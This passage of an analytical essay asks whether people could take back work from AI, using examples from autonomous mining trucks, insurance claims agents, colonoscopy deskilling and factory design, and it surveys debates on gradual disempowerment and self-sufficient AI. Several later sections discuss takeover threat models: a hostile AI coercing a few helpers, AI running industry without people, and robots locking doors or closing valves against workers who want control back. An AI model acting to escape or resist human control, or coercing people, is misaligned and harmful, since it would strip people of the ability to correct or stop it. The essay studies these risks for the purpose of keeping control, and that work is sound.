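People can lose permission to use a control because of ordinary precautions. At Bagdad, the driverless trucks work in a separate zone. Freeport-McMoRan's job advertisement *Autonomous Mining Pit Technician I* lists escorting people and equipment inside that zone among the technician's duties. The technician also carries out "mode changes" at the fuel dock, which presumably include switching a truck between driverless and manual operation. A former driver who now works in another department may know how to drive truck 14 but not be allowed to walk up to it and drive it away.

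The rules are justified because people have been put in danger by trucks they wrongly thought were out of action. If the mine switched off the whole driverless system, it could lift most of the restrictions. Someone would first have to confirm that every truck was in manual mode. The time needed would depend on how many technicians were on shift and whether they could work without the control room.

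The owner of a software system can lock people out of a screen without changing it. Suppose an insurer gives the AI agents that process its claims their own accounts. Its security team then closes the clerks' old accounts, because attackers look for unused ones. The claims form remains, but no clerk can log in. Even clerks who can log in may be unable to make large payments if the company requires a second person to approve each one. With only two clerks left, one absence would stop all large payments.

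People may also be unable to read the agents' records. An agent might keep its notes, including what it promised a customer and why it asked for more evidence, in a store that only its own account can read. A clerk who opened the claim would see the customer's address and the word "pending", but not the notes. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) warns that organisations that write software with AI may tie their knowledge bases, tools and staff skills to one AI model or platform, much as cloud customers become tied to one provider. An insurer tied to a platform in this way could lose the agents' notes when it stopped using the platform, which is when its clerks would need them.

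This failure is easier to repair than a shortage of drivers. An administrator can restore an account in minutes, as long as a person still holds the administrator's login. The company can keep emergency accounts for staff and have agents write their notes in the same record that clerks use, as Salesforce does when people and agents work on the same cases. Neither costs much if somebody arranges it before the agents fail. Restoring access is harder after an attack, because the security team may be closing accounts while clerks are asking for theirs back.

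### When familiar controls are still worth keeping

Supporters of the third step can reply that nobody needs a full reserve of trained workers. If the controls survive, people can learn or relearn them when needed, which takes less time than designing and installing new ones. Bagdad could put drivers in its cabs as soon as it found them, but a mine with cabless trucks would also have to buy or rent trucks with cabs or build enough remote driving stations.

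The reply is strongest when many people elsewhere still do the job with the same controls. Most mining trucks still have drivers, so Bagdad could hire people who already drive similar trucks. They would need to learn the mine's roads and pass its checks, but not how to drive a haul truck. The supply of such drivers would shrink as other mines automated, so the reply weakens as dependence on the software spreads.

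It also requires that the work can wait. If Bagdad could train and approve 20 drivers a month, it would need seven months to reach 139. A mine might survive that delay, but a hospital pharmacy or a power grid could not. An aircraft crew could not learn to fly after the autopilot failed, even if they knew the cockpit well.

Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025), in *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, use a mathematical model to study when a person should rely on AI that will sometimes be unavailable. The best policy can be to use AI whenever possible or to avoid it even when it is available, depending on how often the task comes up, how quickly the person's skill fades and how often they have access to AI. These factors also help to show when keeping an interface for people is enough by itself. If a skill fades slowly and the AI rarely fails, a spare cab and a short refresher may be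 enough. If the skill fades quickly and people might have to take over at any time, they need to keep practising.

Familiar controls help least when the hard part of the work is judgement. A new clerk could learn an insurer's claims form in a morning because the boxes are labelled, but learning which water damage claims to refuse might take a year, and the people who could teach it might have left. After agents had handled claims for some years, their past decisions might be the only detailed record of how the company decided, and the company would now have a reason to distrust them.

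### Fallback on paper and in practice

Many organisations have a plan that tells staff to switch to manual if the AI fails. The fallback is real, rather than merely documented, if staff know when to switch, who can give the order and what to do next, and have recently kept the work going that way. In a chemical plant the difference can be hard to see, because separate safety systems will shut the equipment down whether or not the staff can run it. If an operator has watched a distillation column for three years but never controlled it with the AI off, the plant could pass every shutdown test and still be unable to make anything without the AI.

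The colonoscopy clinics in Poland had something close to a real test of doctors' unaided skill, although they had set it up for another purpose. The AI was off on some days, so researchers could measure how the doctors did without it. A clinic that used AI every day would have no such figure, and a fall in unaided skill could go unnoticed until the system broke. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They don't see a shift in skills as harmful in itself, because if AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. They see a danger when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without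 the AI.

Bainbridge similarly suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need a realistic, more expensive one to practise fast reactions. She noted that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching the process to manual. Those operators were probably better prepared for a failure than colleagues who followed the rules.

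The length of a drill determines what it tests. Bagdad could run all 33 trucks for one shift with 33 former drivers borrowed from other jobs, to show whether they could still drive. A full week would need more than four times as many drivers, and would show whether the rest of the mine could spare them. Drills also reduce production, which gives managers a reason to make them short, rare and easy.

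Kim and colleagues warn about dependence on AI, or AI lock-in, and describe how it could grow from individuals to whole countries. Their scenarios range from people losing skills to national infrastructure failing, and they offer guidance on preparing at each level. The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on lost skills, but the staffing arithmetic suggests that the problem gets worse with scale even if no one loses any skills.

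If a fault in shared software stopped all 5,684 autonomous trucks in GlobalData's count, their owners would need about 24,000 drivers, at 4.2 per truck, though some of those trucks may still have drivers. A successful drill at one mine would not show that enough drivers existed, because that mine could borrow them from mines that were still running.

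## Whether machines that can do human work strengthen or weaken human control

Even if the owners of those driverless trucks found 24,000 drivers, they would still need the power to switch off the driving software. The fourth step of the argument, that people could take the work back, assumes they have that power. But people have power partly because machines can't yet run without them. A humanoid that could do any human job might remove that source of power, even if every cab and control panel stayed in place.

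### An objection to the fourth step

The objection has three premises:

1. A machine that can use every human control can also replace every person who uses one.
2. AI systems that need people for repairs and odd jobs depend on those people, and general-purpose robots would end that dependence.
3. AI could run a world left in human form without first rebuilding it.

If all three are true, the human interfaces that survive will be as useful to AI as they are to people.

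Specialised machines usually leave some work for people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate how long that will last. Lee expects owners to keep choosing robots bolted to the factory floor, each paired with a person who brings the parts or repairs the robot. The machines might do 95% to 99% of a job and people the rest. He treats humanoids as the warning sign, because owners could use them in more and more jobs, which might push the machines' share to 100% after a decade or so.

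Lee's view supports the first two premises, since the last worker leaves only when a robot can both fetch the parts and fit them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people may want other people to keep some jobs, such as babysitting and singing, but workers in those jobs could not shut down a power station by going on strike.

AI's dependence on people could also stop protecting humanity while AI still needs some human workers. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Lee thinks the number will stay large because the work is spread around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. But Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a hostile AI might need only a few people who were willing to help it or whom it could coerce.

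The third premise is true mainly of the early years. Capable humanoids could operate a power station with handwheels, stairs and labelled switches as soon as they arrived, while specialised machines would need someone to design and install them. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, suggests that owners could later mount tools directly on robot arms, so that no hand has to hold them. AI that already ran most of industry could do such rebuilding itself. Workplaces built for people might therefore speed up a shift to AI control, but removing them would not prevent one.

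### Influence that comes from being necessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence economies and governments openly, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and also because these systems can't run without human labour. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has reasons to educate them and give them political rights. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the influence that comes from being needed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

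If machines did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. About 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, which gives workers money to spend and companies a reason to make what workers want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much like the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue. Binder writes that full automation could put every state in this position.

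This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Companies and governments hand over more work to AI because rivals that do so pull ahead. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay prosperous but lose their influence over decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

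A strike shows how this differs from the fourth step. Suppose humanoids drive the ordinary cranes at a port, and the dockers who used to drive them live nearby and remember the job. If the robots failed, the dockers could reopen the port within days. But they could no longer shut it down by striking against a new law, because the robots would keep working. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to take over, so dockers might become scarce before the robots arrived.

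### Replies

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who is not persuaded of that risk and asks when humans were ever in control. Cowen also thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude much, and he expects competing systems to keep each other in check.

thezvi answers that the argument does not need collusion, because competition alone pushes each owner to hand over more decisions. That seems right. Checks and balances have helped ordinary people partly because every side needed workers and soldiers, and a balance between AI systems would not give any of them that reason. Cowen's question about control has more force, since people with little say have less to lose. But even dictators have had to keep their people alive and able to work and fight.

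Another reply is that people can use politics to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that governments could tax the wealth these "A-corps" earn and distribute it, perhaps as a universal basic income. People would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that it only moves the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state for their income while the state stopped depending on them.

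*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts much of that worry and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But its evidence from oil states is shaky. It claims most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi or Omani citizens. Their governments provide generous services but allow little political opposition, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily, so its example supports acting early.

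Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would notice what was happening, organise and resist, and that the process might stall or reverse. He has good historical reason to think so, but whether resistance succeeds may depend on when it happens. Dockers who could close a port this year might be unable to once capable humanoids were common.

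*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. A port that people can still run is one such means. It would not restore the dockers' bargaining power by itself, but a government could switch off the robots without closing the port.

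### When AI could manage without people

Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine raw materials and build new chips. In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

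Part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly a lack of intelligence, so better AI could make much more use of existing bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, energy use and durability. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be economically viable, however good its software. He also recalls visiting a university in Virginia where small delivery robots already seemed to work well. Six years later their maker had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. Yamakawa (2024) likewise treats a system's ability to sustain itself physically as fundamentally different from intelligence.

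Lee's other reason is that some knowledge has never been written down. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's example also counts against the fourth step, since people who took back the chip factories after 30 years of AI control would face the same problem.

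AI's self-sufficiency also depends on where owners deploy the machines. Cotra notes that if people still built and maintained the power plants, even very capable AI systems might struggle to keep the grid going after those people died. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate such work as soon as they can, but thinks AI could take over the world while still relying on people for some physical tasks. Davidad, whom thezvi quotes, expects robotics to delay human extinction for 10 to 20 years but thinks an irrecoverable loss of control could come in one to five. On that view, AI's need for human labour could keep people alive after they had lost control.

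### Robots that build robots

AI's dependence on people would shrink fastest if robots could make more robots. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself, according to Hindustan Times. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, and assembling a robot is much easier than making its parts.

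In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many humanoid robots could be made in factories run by ordinary human workers. They think that if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and current output would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year.

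Labour would be a much weaker limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. If one robot could replace one worker, less than five days' output would be enough to replace all 120,000. If it took three robots to replace each worker, it would take about two weeks' output. People would still have to make the reducers, motors and chips, and mine the metal, until robots could do those jobs too.

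Binder estimates that an economy fully automated with robots could double its physical output about every year. He based this on US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Spending half the output on people's needs would slow the doubling to every 20 months. The estimate assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and he says current systems are not close to that. He also expects growth to start slowly because there are so few robots, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time. He does not think growth would stop if people still had to do a few jobs. If they had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it required more people.

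### Replacing one machine at a time

A good argument on the other side builds on XMAQUINA's point that workers can step in for humanoids. A manager who suspected that the robots were passing faulty parts could put a person at one post for a week and compare the results. If the robots proved untrustworthy, the manager could replace them with people a few at a time while the rest of the factory kept working. A plant with 60 posts that added five workers a week could replace all its robots on one shift in 12 weeks.

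Workstations sized for people also make it easier to change supplier. If one robot maker raised its prices, went bankrupt or released a dangerous update, the owner could buy a rival's humanoids for the same benches. The new robots would need training, and the owner would gain little if both makers used the same AI model. Switching is much harder with a purpose-built line. If a single machine stamps, drills and assembles a product, the owner probably depends on its maker for parts and software, and may have to stop production to replace any of it.

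Clumsy robot hands might even help keep machines operable by people. Lee suggests that owners could get a lot of value from cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands by redesigning machines to have bigger knobs, which people could also turn.

### Two factories

Two hypothetical factories make the same electric pump. In the first, 60 humanoid robots work at ordinary workbenches and are repaired by other humanoids. In the second, a learned controller runs a purpose-built line, and 12 human technicians clear jams and replace worn parts.

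If people had to stop using the AI, they could restart the humanoid factory after clearing away the robots and hiring enough workers. Running it around the clock would take about 250 people, but 60 on a single shift could cover about a quarter of the hours. They would make over half as many pumps as the robots did if they were faster than the robots by the same margin as ZhaoFeng's skilled workers. At the purpose-built factory, the technicians would know the machinery better than anyone, but they could not do its work by hand. They could restart it only if it could also run on simple, fixed-rule programs.

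The answers are nearly reversed if the people leave. The humanoid factory could keep running as long as electricity, materials and spare parts kept arriving. The purpose-built factory would stop at the first jam its controller couldn't clear, perhaps within days. Its 12 technicians could therefore stop production by leaving, a power nobody has over the humanoid factory.

Changing who does the repairs gives two more cases:

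| Factory | Could people restart it without AI? | Could AI run it without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Human workbenches, humanoid repair crew | yes, after hiring and training | yes, while supplies arrive |
| Purpose-built line, human repair crew | only with fixed-rule programs | no, it stops at a serious jam |
| Human workbenches, human repair crew | yes, after hiring and training | only until the robots wear out |
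| Purpose-built line, humanoid repair crew | only with fixed-rule programs | yes, while supplies arrive |

Of the four arrangements, the purpose-built line with humanoid repairers is the worst for human control, and the owner of the second factory could end up with that arrangement by buying a dozen capable robots. Human workbenches with human repairers are the best, but the owner would have to keep paying people for work that robots could do.

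### Two kinds of dependence

The factories show that whether people can do without AI and whether AI can do without people are separate questions. Cotra explains why with a farming example in another post on Planned Obsolescence. Without machines, she guesses, harvests would fall by well over 90%. They would fall by 100% without people, because nobody would operate the tractors and combine harvesters. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

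People have long depended heavily on machines without losing control to them, because the machines depended on people even more. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in an industry by themselves, and "parity" for the point at which removing the AI would reduce output more than removing all the people. Neither threshold measures what people could produce without AI. Farming could pass both while people still knew how to farm without AI, or long after they had forgotten.

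The fourth step covers only whether people can do without AI. If they can, this ability helps in an outage or when one supplier's robots turn out to be faulty, because the owner wants people to take over and nobody stands in their way. It gives less protection against AI systems that resist, or against owners who no longer need anyone else's labour. Unlike a purpose-built line, which is fixed in place, a humanoid that can use every human control can also go and lock a door or close a valve. Workers who wanted the benches back might first have to cut the electricity to the robots' chargers and wait for the batteries to run down, which would work only if people still controlled the power supply.
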